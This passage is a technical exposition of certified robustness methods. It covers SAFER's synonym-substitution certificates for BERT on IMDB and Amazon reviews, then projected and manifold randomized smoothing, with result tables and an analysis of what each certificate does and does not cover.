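SAFER can still certify long reviews because many words' lists overlap completely. Words connected by a chain of synonyms share one list if the group has fewer than 100 words. Swapping one of these words for another then leaves the distribution of copies, and therefore the vote, unchanged. In effect, SAFER merges these texts, much as the finite theorem requires of a complete defence.

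With BERT on IMDB, Ye and colleagues certified 87.35% of reviews. In their set-up, undefended BERT had 91% accuracy on clean reviews and 20.1% under attack. With a smaller network on Amazon reviews, they certified 24.92%, compared with 14.00% for the best earlier method. Their tests of the smaller network on IMDB show how list length affects accuracy.

| Longest list allowed | Clean accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) |
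|---|---|---|
| 20 words | 88.47 | 65.58 |
| 100 words | 88.09 | 81.16 |
| 250 words | 84.83 | 79.98 |
| 1,000 words | 67.54 | 65.13 |

Longer synonym lists overlap more, which narrows the gap between the two columns, but they also include less closely related words, which blur the text's meaning. The guarantee covers only substitutions from the synonym table. When Nguyen and Luu attacked SAFER on IMDB with TextFooler, BERT kept only 39.1% accuracy, but their attacker could choose words outside SAFER's table, so the result doesn't contradict the certificate.

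### Certificates shaped by the manifold

None of the text certificates above uses the data manifold. Two methods tested mainly on images do, and they certify nearly opposite things.

Pfrommer, Anderson and Sojoudi (2023), in *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness*, project an image onto a flat subspace that contains most of the variation in the training data, then vote over noisy copies within that subspace. If the vote withstands any shift up to size R inside the subspace, the prediction holds for every perturbation δ with

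‖Uᵀδ‖ ≤ R,

where Uᵀδ is the part of δ that lies along the subspace. If the subspace is the first of two coordinates and R = 0.3, a shift of (0.2, 50) is covered. The projection discards the second coordinate, so its size doesn't matter.

This proves what a projection defence is meant to achieve. It doesn't conflict with the Defense Trilemma, because the projection slightly alters unattacked images and the certificate covers only inputs on which the vote is clear. A similar certificate for text embeddings would also need a proof that no allowed word substitution moves the embedding by more than R within the subspace. If attacks mostly push embeddings off the manifold, that limit might hold for many texts.

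Niazi, Anani and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations*, certify changes along the manifold instead. For each input, their method finds the 500 most similar training examples and the main directions in which they vary. It adds more noise in directions of greater variation and takes a vote. If the winning label's share is at least p, the certificate covers an ellipsoid that extends

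σ · Φ⁻¹(p) · √λ

in each direction, where σ sets the noise level and √λ is the standard deviation of the neighbours in that direction.

Niazi and colleagues used 100 photographs to test whether a classifier's prediction that a face is smiling could be certified. Ordinary smoothing adds equal noise to every pixel.

| Noise level σ | Certified accuracy, ordinary (%) | Certified accuracy, manifold (%) |
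|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 93 | 92 |
| 0.10 | 72 | 92 |
| 0.50 | 45 | 92 |
| 1.00 | 45 | 86 |

The paper acknowledges that the rows don't compare equal perturbations, because the same σ produces different amounts of noise in the two methods. The certified changes are also small. Each vote used 100 copies, so at the paper's confidence level even a unanimous vote gives p of only about 0.93. The ellipsoid then extends 1.5σ standard deviations in each direction. On that scale, a typical neighbour lies about 22 (√500) units from the neighbours' average, so at σ = 1 the ellipsoid extends only a small part of the way to another real photograph.

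The method offers little protection against the attacks that TMD is designed for. The ellipsoid has no width outside the directions in which the neighbours vary, so it excludes any perturbation that moves outside those directions. Niazi and colleagues say that they target natural variation rather than an adversary. The proof also assumes that the noise stays based on the neighbours of the original input. A deployed system would look up the neighbours of the altered input it received, and the certificate doesn't guarantee that the resulting vote would agree with the original one.

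For each input, the method requires a neighbour search, a calculation of the main directions, and 130 runs of the classifier. Niazi and colleagues applied it to photographs and to image embeddings used to retrieve captions. In caption retrieval, it preserved more correct matches than ordinary smoothing did. They did not test it on a text classifier.
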